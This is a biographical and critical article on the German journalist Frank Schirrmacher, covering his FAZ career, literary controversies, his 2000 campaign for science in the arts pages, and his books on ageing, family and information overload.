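# Frank Schirrmacher: career, books and criticism of technology

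## From literary scholar to co-publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

Frank Schirrmacher (5 September 1959 – 12 June 2014) was a German literary scholar, journalist and author who ran the arts and science pages of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) for twenty years. The FAZ, a national daily that first appeared in 1949, has long had a reputation for conservatism. Like most German newspapers, it has a feuilleton, an arts and ideas section that reviews books, plays and concerts and carries long essays on history, politics and science. German disputes about the Nazi past are as likely to start there as on the political pages.

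The FAZ has no editor-in-chief. A small group of co-publishers (Herausgeber), five in Schirrmacher's time, directs the paper jointly, and each takes charge of certain sections. The English word is a little misleading, since a foundation, not the co-publishers, owns the paper. Each co-publisher decides on subjects, space and staff in his own sections and has no editorial superior. Schirrmacher became a co-publisher at 34. He used the position at first mainly for disputes about literature, and from 2000 also for genetics and computing.

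### The Kafka thesis

Schirrmacher came from Wiesbaden, where his father was a civil servant. According to the entry *Schirrmacher, Frank* in the City of Wiesbaden's encyclopedia, he finished school there in 1979, studied German and English in Heidelberg and philosophy and literature in Cambridge, and took his master's degree in 1984. The entry dates his doctorate to 1985, while other biographical accounts give 1988 and the University of Siegen. The earlier date must be wrong, because the German National Library lists his thesis, *Schrift als Tradition*, as a 180-page Siegen dissertation from 1987. The thesis is dated August of that year, which fits a degree in 1988. By the time he finished it, Schirrmacher had been an editor at the FAZ for two years. An obituary by the news agency dpa, carried by the Belgian broadcaster BRF, wrongly places his move to the paper after the dissertation.

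Schirrmacher's "Writing as Tradition" examines the deconstruction of the literary canon in Kafka and Harold Bloom, as its subtitle puts it. Deconstruction is a way of reading, made famous by the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, in which the critic looks for places where a text works against the meaning it seems to establish. Bloom, an American critic at Yale, had argued in *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973) that strong poets misread their great predecessors to make room for themselves, and that the canon is the result of a long series of such misreadings. On this view tradition consists of rewriting, which is roughly the idea in Schirrmacher's main title.

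Kafka suits the theory. The German word *Schrift* means both writing and scripture. In *The Trial*, a prison chaplain tells Josef K. a parable, takes him through rival interpretations of it, and remarks that the *Schrift* is unalterable and that the opinions about it often only express despair. In 1987, the same year as the thesis, Suhrkamp published *Verteidigung der Schrift. Kafkas "Prozess"*, a 220-page paperback of essays on the novel, edited by Schirrmacher.

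In May 1996, when Schirrmacher had been a co-publisher for two years, Der Spiegel charged that most of his dissertation had already served as his master's thesis and had also appeared in a Suhrkamp book. The article, titled "Überflieger im Abwind" (roughly, "High-flyer in a downdraught"), added that his statements about his own life were inconsistent. The Suhrkamp volume on *The Trial* is a collection of essays and can hardly have contained most of a 180-page thesis, so the charge rests mainly on the 1984 master's thesis. Reusing one's own work is a lesser offence than taking someone else's, but a doctorate should certify new research, which by Der Spiegel's account most of his dissertation was not.

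Schirrmacher kept his doctorate and his job. The German Literature Archive's *Schirrmacher, Frank (1959-2014)* lists him as Dr. phil. and as co-publisher until his death. But he was never quite free of the suspicion that he had embellished his biography. When he died in 2014, the journalist Michael Angele, who later wrote his biography, compared him to Felix Krull, the charming confidence man of Thomas Mann's last novel.

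### Trainee, literary editor, co-publisher

The political scientist Dolf Sternberger recommended Schirrmacher to Joachim Fest, the biographer of Hitler and the co-publisher then responsible for the feuilleton. Fest took him on as a trainee in 1984, and Schirrmacher became an editor on 1 July 1985.

A year later, in June 1986, Fest's feuilleton printed a speech by the historian Ernst Nolte, who presented the Nazi murders as partly a reaction to earlier Soviet ones. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered in the weekly Die Zeit, and the Historikerstreit, or historians' dispute, that followed occupied the country's professors for months. In *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher*, an essay for the political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, Albrecht von Lucke (2014) describes the young Schirrmacher as Fest's assistant in this affair. He regards the dispute as the last great German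 debate that universities started. Later debates, he writes, began in the media, and Schirrmacher was the driving force.

On 1 January 1989 Schirrmacher succeeded Marcel Reich-Ranicki, the best-known literary critic in the country, as head of the desk called "Literature and Literary Life". Both the City of Wiesbaden and dpa name this desk as the one he inherited. Von Lucke mistakenly makes him head of the entire feuilleton from that date, a post Fest held until 1994. Sundermeier (2014), in *Der Herr des Feuilletons*, an obituary in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, also distinguishes the two posts, describing Schirrmacher as the youngest head of the literature desk, after Reich-Ranicki, and then the youngest head of the feuilleton, after Fest.

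Schirrmacher's promotion in 1994 surprised the trade. In an obituary, *Farewell To My Friend Frank Schirrmacher* (2014), the magazine publisher Hubert Burda recalled that the German publishers all wondered whether it would work, and that Fest could hardly hide his own scepticism. Burda also remembered that Schirrmacher, as a young literary editor, liked to praise the realism of Ernst Jünger, a writer of the nationalist right, over the ideological literature of the day. That preference partly explains his first big quarrel.

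### Wolf, Walser and Grass

In June 1990, with East Germany in its last months, its most prominent novelist, Christa Wolf, published *Was bleibt* (What Remains), a story about a writer in East Berlin whom the Stasi, the state security service, openly watches. Wolf had written it in 1979 and revised it in November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell. Schirrmacher in the FAZ and Ulrich Greiner in Die Zeit attacked it within a day of each other, and both criticized Wolf for publishing it only when it could no longer do her any harm. Schirrmacher went further, reading her speeches and essays alongside the story as evidence of an authoritarian character. He argued that she had treated the state as a kind of family and her disappointments with it as family trouble, and so had never brought herself to judge it as a dictatorship.

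Günter Grass was among those who defended Wolf. Her defenders objected that Western critics were demanding a courage that nobody had asked of the critics themselves, and they suspected that the attack was aimed at the literary left in both German states. Schirrmacher strengthened this suspicion on 2 October 1990, the eve of unification, with an article that said farewell to the literature of the Federal Republic too. He argued that its leading writers had drawn much of their standing from their political role as the conscience of the young republic, and that this role was over. In 1993 Wolf disclosed that she had informed for the Stasi between 1959 and 1962. This embarrassed her defenders, but Schirrmacher had not known it in 1990 and his argument did not depend on it.

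Schirrmacher was at first an ally of the novelist Martin Walser. On 11 October 1998 Walser received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt, and Schirrmacher gave the speech honouring him. Walser then said he had learned to look away from pictures of the Nazi camps, and complained that people used Auschwitz as a "moral cudgel" against the Germans. Most of the audience stood and applauded. Ignatz Bubis, the head of the Central Council of Jews in Germany and a survivor of the camps, accused Walser of intellectual arson.

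The FAZ gave the argument space for weeks. In December Schirrmacher brought Walser and Bubis together for a conversation, which he printed. In it, Bubis withdrew the word "arson". In 1999 Schirrmacher edited a thick volume of documents on the affair. Burda thought this "orchestration" first made everyone talk about him. Schirrmacher was an odd choice to chair the dispute because he had already taken a side. He had praised Walser from the podium at the prize ceremony, and Sundermeier lists his applause for the speech among the proofs that he always courted Walser.

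He broke publicly with Walser less than four years later. Walser had offered the FAZ his new novel, *Tod eines Kritikers* (Death of a Critic), for serialisation. In the novel, police suspect a writer of murdering a powerful television critic, whom readers easily recognised as Reich-Ranicki, a Jew who had survived the Warsaw ghetto. In an open letter of 29 May 2002, Schirrmacher refused to print the novel. He called it a document of hatred, accused Walser of playing with the murder of a Jew and found antisemitic clichés in the portrait.

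The most serious objection to what Schirrmacher did was that he had condemned a book his readers could not check, since hardly anyone outside the trade had seen Walser's text. He was also defending Reich-Ranicki, his own predecessor and close friend. Sundermeier agreed that the novel had an antisemitic colouring, but thought that Schirrmacher objected because Walser had defamed Reich-Ranicki, and that nothing came of the objection. The last judgment is too harsh, because Walser's publisher, Suhrkamp, changed the text before the book came out, and critics rarely alter a novel by reviewing it in advance.

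The Grass interview of August 2006 drew the widest attention. Grass had won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1999 and spent decades reminding Germans of their past. Discussing his memoir, *Peeling the Onion*, he told Schirrmacher that the Waffen-SS, the combat force of the SS, had drafted him at 17 in the last months of the war. He had kept this quiet for some sixty years. The admission set off a debate well beyond Germany, and his publisher had to release the memoir earlier than planned.

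Few people could object to printing such a statement, so critics questioned Schirrmacher's motive. In Sundermeier's view, he also wanted to embarrass a vain Social Democrat. That may be so, given how Schirrmacher had written about Grass's generation in 1990, but Grass was about to publish the fact in his own book anyway. Schirrmacher provided the platform and the timing, which helped Grass's book sales as much as the newspaper's.

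### The editor and his staff

The feuilleton that Schirrmacher took over in 1994 was learned and rather closed. According to Sundermeier, he kept the essays on Goethe and Beethoven and added pop music, American television series and arguments among scientists. At the end of the 1990s he started the Berliner Seiten, a supplement that ran essays on the new capital where readers might have expected local news. In September 2001, under his direction, the FAZ made its regional Sunday edition national. The press was booming around 2000, and he hired freely from other papers. When the boom ended, the Berliner Seiten closed in 2002, Schirrmacher had to cut pages from the feuilleton, and the FAZ laid off staff for the first time in its history.

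Others had left voluntarily. Von Lucke counted eleven editors, including Jens Jessen, Gustav Seibt and Ulrich Raulff, who left in two waves after quarrelling with Schirrmacher over the direction of the feuilleton. The publisher and columnist Jakob Augstein described a great migration in 2001 between the culture desks of the FAZ and its Munich rival, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and wrote that those who had been there still recalled it with a shudder.

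Thomas Steinfeld was among those who moved to Munich. In 2012 he was revealed as the co-author of a pseudonymous crime novel, *Der Sturm*, in which a newspaper chief is killed. Many readers took the victim for Schirrmacher, though Steinfeld disputed this. The novel compares the way the victim runs his paper to the way a banker runs a hedge fund. Augstein found the comparison spiteful but rather good. He wrote that Schirrmacher speculated in ideas and would step over the bodies of worthier colleagues, but produced the best feuilleton in the country.

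Admirers most often praise him for that return. The Irish Times' *Prominent German intellectual dies suddenly* credited his section with a reputation as a liberal counterweight to the conservative leanings elsewhere in the FAZ. According to the trade magazine W&V's *Dieser kluge Kopf wird uns fehlen*, the paper itself called him the most powerful cultural journalist Germany had ever had. Obituaries by employers and friends prove little, and even Augstein's verdict deserves less weight because he published the same opinion many times. Der Umblätterer's *Jakob Augsteins Baukasten* (2015), a compilation by a blog that follows the German feuilletons, compared seven of Augstein's pieces on Schirrmacher from 2006 to 2015 and found the same passages in one after another.

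The tribute in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Man of the Future* by Seibt, Franziska Augstein and Kreye (2014), is better evidence, because Seibt had walked out on Schirrmacher. It called his persistence in pursuing a subject unique and said he had it examined from every side, by people who were involved and people who were not. Jessen, who had also left, wrote that there was a feuilleton before Schirrmacher and one after him.

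Von Lucke grants all this. He thinks that making the FAZ feuilleton the stage for the republic's intellectual debates was probably Schirrmacher's greatest achievement, and he rejects the complaint that Schirrmacher merely drained politics of content. He criticizes the type of intellectual that emerged there, and contrasts Schirrmacher with Habermas, who was born thirty years earlier. Habermas held a university chair, formed a school and kept his positions over a lifetime, whereas Schirrmacher worked from a newspaper, built a network and changed positions easily. Von Lucke's main example of such a change is Schirrmacher's view of free markets. He calls this type the "media intellectual", someone who takes up a subject that people are already discussing, intensifies the debate and keeps the paper covering it for months. Jessen observed that if there was nothing to debate, the debate itself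 would create its subject.

To decide whether this still counts as intellectual work, von Lucke borrows two tests from Habermas. The first is that an intellectual must sense what matters and get agitated about it while everyone else carries on as usual, which Schirrmacher easily passes. The second is that an intellectual should not use the influence that words bring as a means to power, and von Lucke thinks Schirrmacher fails it. Bild, the mass-market tabloid, and Der Spiegel printed advance extracts from his books, which helped make them bestsellers. In return, Bild could use his work freely. Its editor, Kai Diekmann, once ran a shortened version of a Schirrmacher article on foreigners' hostility to Germans, apparently without asking. Von Lucke describes the three titles as a power cartel whose members had largely stopped checking one another. "Cartel" is a strong word for what may have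 been friendship and shared commercial interest, but those could also have led the titles to stop checking one another. In 1996, by contrast, Der Spiegel had scrutinized Schirrmacher's dissertation.

People at the paper accused Schirrmacher of instilling fear. Michael Angele, who published the portrait *Schirrmacher* in 2018, had written for the paper's Berliner Seiten before he joined Augstein's weekly, Der Freitag, according to Aufbau Verlage's *Michael Angele*. The Berlin venue Kesselhaus, announcing the book's launch, promised a picture of the "childlike emperor", as people called Schirrmacher, with his will to power and his liking for intrigue and grand gestures.

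Johann Hinrich Claussen, a Protestant theologian and self-confessed feuilleton addict, writes in *Machterwerb und Machtmissbrauch* (2025) that he read the biography six years late, hoping to revisit a golden age. To him it read like a picaresque novel about a gifted, very well-read impostor with no real substance, and also like a textbook on how to gain power and abuse it. He did not find it funny that a newspaper chief in those days could keep his subordinates in fear and break them.

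Claussen gives no incidents and had stopped reading Schirrmacher's articles years before, so his judgement of their substance is less reliable than his account of the regime, for which he had Angele's book as a source. The eleven resignations support that account, although a quarrel over a section's direction does not in itself show that staff were afraid. Sundermeier, who was no friend of Schirrmacher, also saw him as a patriarch who loved the people he drove hard and defended them when management wanted a smaller newsroom. Schirrmacher probably both frightened and protected his staff. In the spring of 2014, with consultants at the paper and redundancies likely, he was still telling Der Spiegel that the FAZ's own reader research disproved the demand for shorter articles, and he had just moved the feuilleton ahead of the business pages.

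## Science in the arts pages and the bestsellers on ageing and the family, 2000 to 2008

Until the spring of 2000, the FAZ covered genetics and computers in its science pages, its business section and its pages on technology and motoring. Schirrmacher ended this division on 23 May with a manifesto headlined "Die Nachschulung" (roughly, "The Retraining"). For the rest of that summer he filled the arts pages with articles on genetics, artificial intelligence and microscopic robots.

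### The manifesto

In *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech* (the English title), Schirrmacher (2000) accused European intellectuals of sleeping through a revolution. The geneticist Craig Venter's company had nearly finished sequencing the human genome, and the public treated this as a matter for the Patent Office. People talked about their dependence on data networks only when the "love bug", an e-mail virus, shut systems down for a day.

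Schirrmacher thought Europeans had missed the point of the new age because they had experienced it as a series of retraining courses, from typewriter to computer to Internet, and so thought of it as another invention like the car or the refrigerator. He was sure this was a mistake, but much less sure what to expect. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that the next twenty years of biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing would change daily life more than the whole twentieth century had. Schirrmacher accepted that Kurzweil might be wrong, and asked only that Europeans discuss his prediction.

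Nearly everyone Schirrmacher cited was American. Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", told him that Europe had stopped thinking but had already supplied the software, because computers could run Kant and Heidegger once they began to ask about being and consciousness. Danny Hillis, who built supercomputers, was constructing a clock to run for 10,000 years. In the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria in New York, Schirrmacher watched Ben Goertzel, aged about 30, use a fifteen-minute meeting to explain his plan for an artificial intelligence on the Internet to Nathan Myhrvold, who had made a fortune directing research at Microsoft. Schirrmacher wrote about engineers as a literary critic writes about a new school of poets, and this meeting reminded him of the young Heine calling on Goethe.

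Schirrmacher was less comfortable with their numbers. Myhrvold said that computers had become a million times faster since 1970, and Schirrmacher correctly described this as the difference between a year and thirty seconds. But he then claimed that a computer in 2010 would do in thirty seconds what would have taken a 1970s machine a million years. At Myhrvold's rate of growth, the right answer is about a century. The English text also gives the number of ways to arrange 59 objects as 10 to the power of 20, instead of about 10 to the power of 80. The translator or printer may be responsible for some of these errors, and the argument doesn't depend on them, but Schirrmacher was criticising other humanists for ignoring this kind of calculation.

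The manifesto ended with a promise that over the following months the FAZ would print articles by the theoreticians of the "third culture", so that Europe could help write "the code for tomorrow" instead of supplying only melancholy. The term "third culture" goes back to the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who complained in 1959 that literary people and scientists no longer understood each other and later hoped for a third culture in which they would. John Brockman, a New York literary agent, redefined it to mean scientists explaining the world to the public themselves, without waiting for the humanists.

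Brockman also sold their books. He represented more than 150 scientists, according to *The Victory of the Third Culture (Der Sieg der dritten Kultur)* (2000), an article from the weekly Die Woche republished on Brockman's website Edge. In June, Edge and the FAZ simultaneously published a manifesto by one of his own authors, the computer scientist David Gelernter. In July they did the same with an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, according to Edge's *archive 2000* (2000). The arrangement gave the FAZ good texts quickly and brought Brockman's authors a great deal of free publicity in Germany's most respected arts pages.

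Brockman (2000) sent the manifesto in English to his mailing list in *Edge 71*, along with replies. Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, called it an endearingly almost random sample of thinkers. Sebastian Schnitzenbaumer, who ran a software company in Munich, found it biased because it left out young German founders like himself. Kai Krause, a German software designer back from California, welcomed the attack on entrenched habits but objected to telling several hundred million people that they had stopped thinking. He wrote that plenty of Germans were thinking, but nobody abroad had heard of them because their work did not translate. The psychologist David Myers suggested that the FAZ look at whether the Internet isolated people and made them depressed, which is closer to what Schirrmacher wrote about nine years later.

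Schnitzenbaumer and Krause's objection was reasonable, since Schirrmacher's evidence for Europe's silence consisted largely of a remark by Lanier and an imaginary intellectual struggling with a word processor. Von Lucke likewise notes in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik that Schirrmacher joined a discussion of biotechnology and nanotechnology already under way and made it his own. But von Lucke credits him with forcing these subjects into the feuilleton almost single-handedly, against colleagues who wanted to keep it for theatre, music and literature.

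### Joy, the genome and the nanorobots

The first major text in the series, in early June, was Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the American magazine Wired. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was not opposed to machines, but he described how a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar had frightened him. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanorobots, which are machines on the scale of molecules, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

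Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither, so that small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply, is typical of the technologists' reaction. It criticizes the proposal as unrealistic and Joy as not well read, but praises his courage in setting out his fears.

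Joy took a second worry from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that Kurzweil had quoted in a book. In this scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for anyone to switch the machines off. The machines do not seize power. The self-copying robots got most of the attention in 2000, but the Kaczynski passage matters more for Schirrmacher's later work, since dependence on machine decisions became his main subject from 2009.

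On 27 June, the day after the White House announced a draft of the human genome, the FAZ filled six pages of its feuilleton with the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the chemical building blocks of DNA. The paper reported that Venter had sent the data at three in the morning and that it was the last sequence his company had decoded. Hermes (2000), in *Avantgarde spielen*, an article for Jungle World, misdates the pages to July but describes them well as a sound poem. Nobody could read the pages, and they held only a tiny fraction of the genome's roughly three billion letters. The draft itself still had large gaps. But printing the sequence in the feuilleton was a very clear statement that science belonged in the arts section, and the pages remain the best-known thing Schirrmacher published.

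That summer he also went to Texas to see Robert Freitas, who had answered Joy. Freitas worked at Zyvex, a company near Dallas that hoped to build materials atom by atom. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered the worst case, in which runaway nanorobots turn all living matter into copies of themselves. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He estimated that the smallest machine that could do this would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If a starting mass M grows to M·e^(t/τ) after a time t, where τ is the copying time, one such machine needs about 76 copying times, or a little over two hours, to use up the carbon in the biosphere. The swarm would take weeks to spread on the wind from a single site, but someone could remove that delay by releasing it at enough sites.

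Freitas argued that a swarm's heat would reveal it in time to stop it. Taking matter apart and rebuilding it requires roughly 100 megajoules per kilogram, so a fast swarm would give off enough heat for satellites to detect it at once. A swarm slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need some 20 months to finish, which he considered ample time to send in defensive robots. He recommended permanent infrared surveillance of the Earth, a research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves in the open.

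Freitas conceded a good deal to Joy, because his defence works only if somebody has prepared it beforehand. He also admitted that in a deliberate attack, once the machines had multiplied unnoticed and begun to destroy, preparation would be the defenders' only remaining advantage. Joy did not trust a protective shield of nanorobots, since the shield itself might damage the biosphere. Freitas and Ralph Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defences.

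Schirrmacher (2000), in *Beyond 2001*, began by welcoming a reply from Freitas that would send Joy's worries back to science fiction. Then he noticed that its calculations were meant to help governments detect nanorobots, not to settle whether nanorobots were possible. This was a sharp observation, but he did not press Freitas on it. He took neither side and left the possibilities and hazards to "better informed colleagues". He was more interested in where the engineers' ideas had come from. Freitas called himself a dyed-in-the-wool Trekkie, and Joy had watched Star Trek on Thursday nights while his parents were out bowling. Schirrmacher compared them to Heinrich Schliemann, who read Homer and went to dig up Troy, except that these men had the money to build what they had seen on television. Many in the laboratory also wanted their bodies frozen after death. European intellectuals laughed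 at all this, but Schirrmacher thought that Germans in particular should know from the twentieth century what happens when people try to live up to powerful images.

This is the best thing he wrote that summer, and it does not depend on whether nanorobots can exist. But at one point he relied on authority, presenting the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley as a patron of Freitas. In 2001 Smalley argued in Scientific American that self-copying nanorobots of this kind were chemically impossible. Edge published Schirrmacher's essay with comments by Krause, Brand, Lanier, the science writer Clifford Pickover and the novelist Bruce Sterling.

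By August, Hermes was criticising the FAZ, a conservative newspaper, for its "hysterical" approval of high technology. He wrote that it lectured its readers daily about an American elite that Germany had failed to notice, although this elite seemed to consist of just Kurzweil and Joy. Schirrmacher's introduction to Joy's essay had sounded like a warning from Cassandra, but Hermes thought he was really enthralled. Hermes also objected that the FAZ ignored a decade of German-language debate on the same subjects, including the Hamburg exhibition "Posthuman" and the Ars Electronica festival's programme on genetic art. He questioned what purpose an arts section would serve if machines were soon to solve every problem and write novels.

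The charge of uncritical enthusiasm is only partly right, since the newspaper opened its campaign with Joy, who warned of the dangers. Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the future they predicted would be good, but both expected it to come. The series offered little to readers who doubted that it would, and Schirrmacher had declined to judge the question in Dallas.

Schirrmacher seems to have changed his argument during the autumn. In a Die Welt article that Edge (2000) republished in English, Alan Posener reported that, after criticism inside the FAZ, Schirrmacher now justified the attention to science by the dangers of technology. Posener still found the tone prophetic. He wanted the arts pages to supply the history and philosophy that scientists lacked, and he quoted Brockman as saying that Schirrmacher's third culture was not Brockman's own. Brockman complained that Posener had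 taken the remark out of context and praised Schirrmacher for starting a serious debate, though he had business reasons to be polite. Even so, as a feuilleton editor asking what Star Trek did to engineers, Schirrmacher was closer to Snow's third culture than to Brockman's.

### "Das Methusalem-Komplott"

Longer life had been one of the promises of the new biology. In 2004 Schirrmacher published *Das Methusalem-Komplott* (The Methuselah Conspiracy), about the problems it would bring. It was the first book he had written, rather than edited, since his thesis. It sold more than a million copies in Germany and appeared in 14 languages.

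The argument starts from Germany's low birth rate and rising life expectancy. German women had been having about 1.4 children each since the 1970s, well below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population stable, so each generation was roughly a third smaller than its parents'. The large cohorts born in the 1950s and 1960s would grow old with fewer workers to support them. This matters directly in Germany because current contributions fund current state pensions.

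Schirrmacher concluded from this that there would be a war between the generations. He addressed his readers as conscripts who did not yet know they had been called up. People aged 20, 30 or 60 in 2004 would be on the older side when the fighting started, he wrote, and one of the bitterest armies ever to march against the old was forming on the horizon. He wrote that the real shock would probably come between 2010 and 2020.

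The book's next argument, its most original, is psychological. Schirrmacher held that society strips ageing people of their self-confidence, their jobs and even their life stories. He argued that his readers had helped to build that society and would one day face their own contempt for the old. If its humiliating images of age survived, he warned, a climate of sadness and fear would follow. Some evidence suggests that such images do harm. The psychologist Becca Levy and her colleagues reported in 2002 that older Americans with a positive view of their own ageing lived about seven and a half years longer than those with a negative one. They controlled for health, but people may still think well of ageing partly because they are ageing well.

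The conspiracy in the title of *Das Methusalem-Komplott* is therefore a revolt against the prevailing picture of old age. Schirrmacher called on people in middle age to join it while they still had the strength and the positions to change that picture. He wanted to change how people thought of 70-year-olds, so pension reform alone would not have satisfied him.

Schirrmacher's argument is weak where it casts the old as victims of a war between generations. His demographic argument implies that they will be numerous, and large groups of reliable voters are rarely victims in a democracy. About two in five Germans entitled to vote in 2025 were 60 or older.

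Von Lucke thinks Schirrmacher chose the military language deliberately, with Bild in mind, which, like Der Spiegel, ran advance extracts from his books. He also thinks Schirrmacher followed his usual method, joining a debate on demography that was already growing, which the FAZ then amplified for months. That is fair, but a million buyers suggest that the official reports on the subject had not reached most people.

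### The shock that was due between 2010 and 2020

In the summer of 2014, ten years after publication, von Lucke found the tone of the book "downright insane" and its forecast a horror vision with no basis in reality. Germany had just allowed people with 45 years of contributions to retire at 63 on a full pension, which made the idea of a war on the old easy to ridicule. But less than half of the period that Schirrmacher had named had passed.

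The demographic part of the forecast has held up. According to the Federal Statistical Office, Germany had about 30 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2004, about 37 in 2020 and about 39 in 2024. The ratio would have risen faster without immigration. The birth rate recovered to almost 1.6 children per woman in the 2010s but had fallen back to 1.35 by 2024, almost the same as when the book came out.

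Schirrmacher's dates were wrong, and he could have known it. The largest cohort born in Germany since the war, that of 1964, turns 65 in 2029. The decade from 2010 to 2020 was fairly comfortable, with the baby boomers still working and paying contributions. The share of Germans aged 55 to 64 with a job rose from about 42 percent in 2004 to about 72 percent in 2020, although Schirrmacher had listed jobs among the things that society takes from the ageing. Parliament had decided in 2007 to raise the pension age gradually to 67, and firms were short of staff.

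A dispute between generations eventually reached parliament in the autumn of 2025, when the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wanted to hold the standard pension at 48 percent of average earnings until 2031. Eighteen young Christian Democrat members threatened to vote against their own government because the bill would also raise spending after 2031, by an estimated 120 billion euros up to 2040. The coalition had a majority of only twelve. The bill passed on 5 December 2025, and the government left the longer-term question to a commission that began work in January 2026.

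This dispute was very unlike the war in the book. The young members accepted the pensions of people already retired and argued about who would pay in the 2030s, and they lost. If either side had reason to feel outnumbered, it was the young. Von Lucke was therefore right about the hatred and the humiliation, but wrong to say that the vision had no basis. Schirrmacher got the arithmetic right, but he set the crisis about ten years too early and was wrong about which generation would be weaker.

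### "Minimum"

In *Minimum* (2006), also a bestseller, Schirrmacher turned from the shortage of children to that of relatives. He argued that the family, the smallest unit of society, was dissolving, and that people's close relationships were shrinking to the minimum of the title. In his view, this would matter most in an emergency, because relatives help one another without asking for anything in return.

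Schirrmacher's main example is the Donner Party, a group of 87 settlers trapped by snow in California's Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846. About forty died, and some of the survivors ate the dead. People with large families around them, children and grandparents included, survived more often than strong young men travelling alone. He concluded that kinship had kept the families alive.

The pattern is real, and the anthropologist Donald Grayson had documented it in 1990, but the explanation is less certain. Men in the party died at about twice the rate of women, and those travelling alone were mostly men, many of them hired hands who had done the heaviest work on the trail and reached the mountains exhausted. With so few people, it is hard to separate the effect of having no family from the effects of sex and hard labour. It is even harder to generalise from a snowbound camp to a country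 with health insurance and state pensions, which exist partly to support people without relatives.

Critics accused Schirrmacher of exaggerating his statistics and promoting a conservative view of the family. The German data of the time made it easy to exaggerate. Until 2008 the country's main household survey did not record how many children women had given birth to, and researchers who counted only the children still living at home overestimated childlessness, above all among graduates. Whether the book promotes a conservative view depends on what one takes it to recommend. Its claim that relatives help each other in a crisis describes behaviour, and could equally support paid leave for carers or more nurseries. Schirrmacher wrote much more about what a society loses when it loses its families than about what might make it easier to have a family. Bild and Der Spiegel again printed extracts,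 and another long debate followed in the press.

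## The argument of "Payback" that computers were changing human thought, 2009 to 2010

After writing about shortages of children and relatives, Schirrmacher (2009) turned to a shortage of attention in *Payback*. He began by admitting that his head could no longer keep up. He compared himself to an air traffic controller, managing text messages, e-mails, feeds and news sites and always worrying that he had overlooked the one thing that mattered. He had become forgetful and no longer knew whether what he forgot was important. He added that he had enjoyed computers since he got a toy one for his confirmation, and that he would be lost without Google.

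The title refers to a German loyalty card whose holders collect points on their shopping and exchange them for goods. The book came out in November 2009 and became a bestseller. Shortly before, Brockman had interviewed Schirrmacher in Frankfurt for Edge. In that interview, *The Age of the Informavore*, Schirrmacher (2009) went through the argument in English, and fifteen people besides Brockman wrote replies. The psychologist George Miller coined the word "informavore" in the 1980s for an organism that consumes information as others consume food, and Schirrmacher applied it to people online.

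### Too much information, and software to sort it

Schirrmacher argued that information consumes attention and that people no longer had enough attention for all of it. He then drew on Darwin, who had learned from Thomas Malthus that a population that outgrows its food supply has to compete for food. Schirrmacher thought ideas now competed in the same way for a place in people's minds. This competition had affected newspapers, publishers and the music industry first, and he expected it to affect each person's memory, friendships and career.

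The economist Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Schirrmacher added the idea of a struggle for survival, but he had little evidence that the problem had become so much worse. He cited an estimate from Berkeley that people had stored five exabytes (five billion gigabytes) of new information in a single year, and inferred that each piece must have been sent by one person and read by another. Most of it was on hard disks, where nobody had to read it. In the 2011 paperback, Schirrmacher removed the words about sending and reading and mentioned only production and storage. This made the sentence more accurate, but the figure no longer supported his point, because stored information takes up no attention unless someone reads it.

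He was careless with other evidence too. He wrote that a mistrial caused by nine jurors' Internet searches had happened in New York, when it had happened in Florida. He also borrowed a line from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show that overloaded people were probably a majority. The line almost certainly came from a 2003 newspaper article in which Dennett was writing about atheists. Mostly he generalised from his own experience, as he cheerfully admitted.

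Several people who replied to Schirrmacher on Edge questioned his argument. The computer scientist David Gelernter asked when people had ever not forgotten things, and thought that Schirrmacher had made an observation about the invention of writing. Annalena McAfee, who had edited the Guardian's literary supplement, wanted studies of memory loss among the young before drawing any conclusion. She wrote that anyone with access to a library had always had more to read than one brain could hold.

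People who cannot sort the flood of information themselves need software to do it. Schirrmacher's main example was Google, which ranked a page by the links that pointed to it and gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. A page near the top attracts more readers, some of them link to it, and it rises further. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse which says that those who have will be given more. He feared that pages that were more relevant would go unseen.

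The loop is real, but Schirrmacher probably overrated it. In 2006 the physicist Santo Fortunato and his colleagues compared website traffic with what such a loop predicts, and found that search engines spread visitors more evenly than expected. People search for very different things, and a rare query leads to an obscure page. Schirrmacher's more general point was that somebody else had written the rule that ordered the search results, and that hardly any user knew what it was. That point doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

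### Digital Taylorism

Schirrmacher thought that people were now fitting their brains to computers as they had once fitted their muscles to machines. He called this digital Taylorism, after Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who around 1900 timed factory workers with a stopwatch and reorganised their movements to maximise output. People wrote a document, checked their mail and chatted at the same time because the computer could run all three programs at once. He titled one chapter "Multitasking Is Bodily Harm".

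Schirrmacher noted that Taylor's factory workers could call the work inhuman and blame somebody else for their exhaustion. But people who could not keep up with their screens told him that they just weren't good at it and that it was their own problem. This is the most perceptive point in the argument, and it does not depend on brain science. The writer Evgeny Morozov described something similar in his reply, writing that people used to compare their careers with those of old classmates once a year at a reunion, but Facebook now made them do it all the time.

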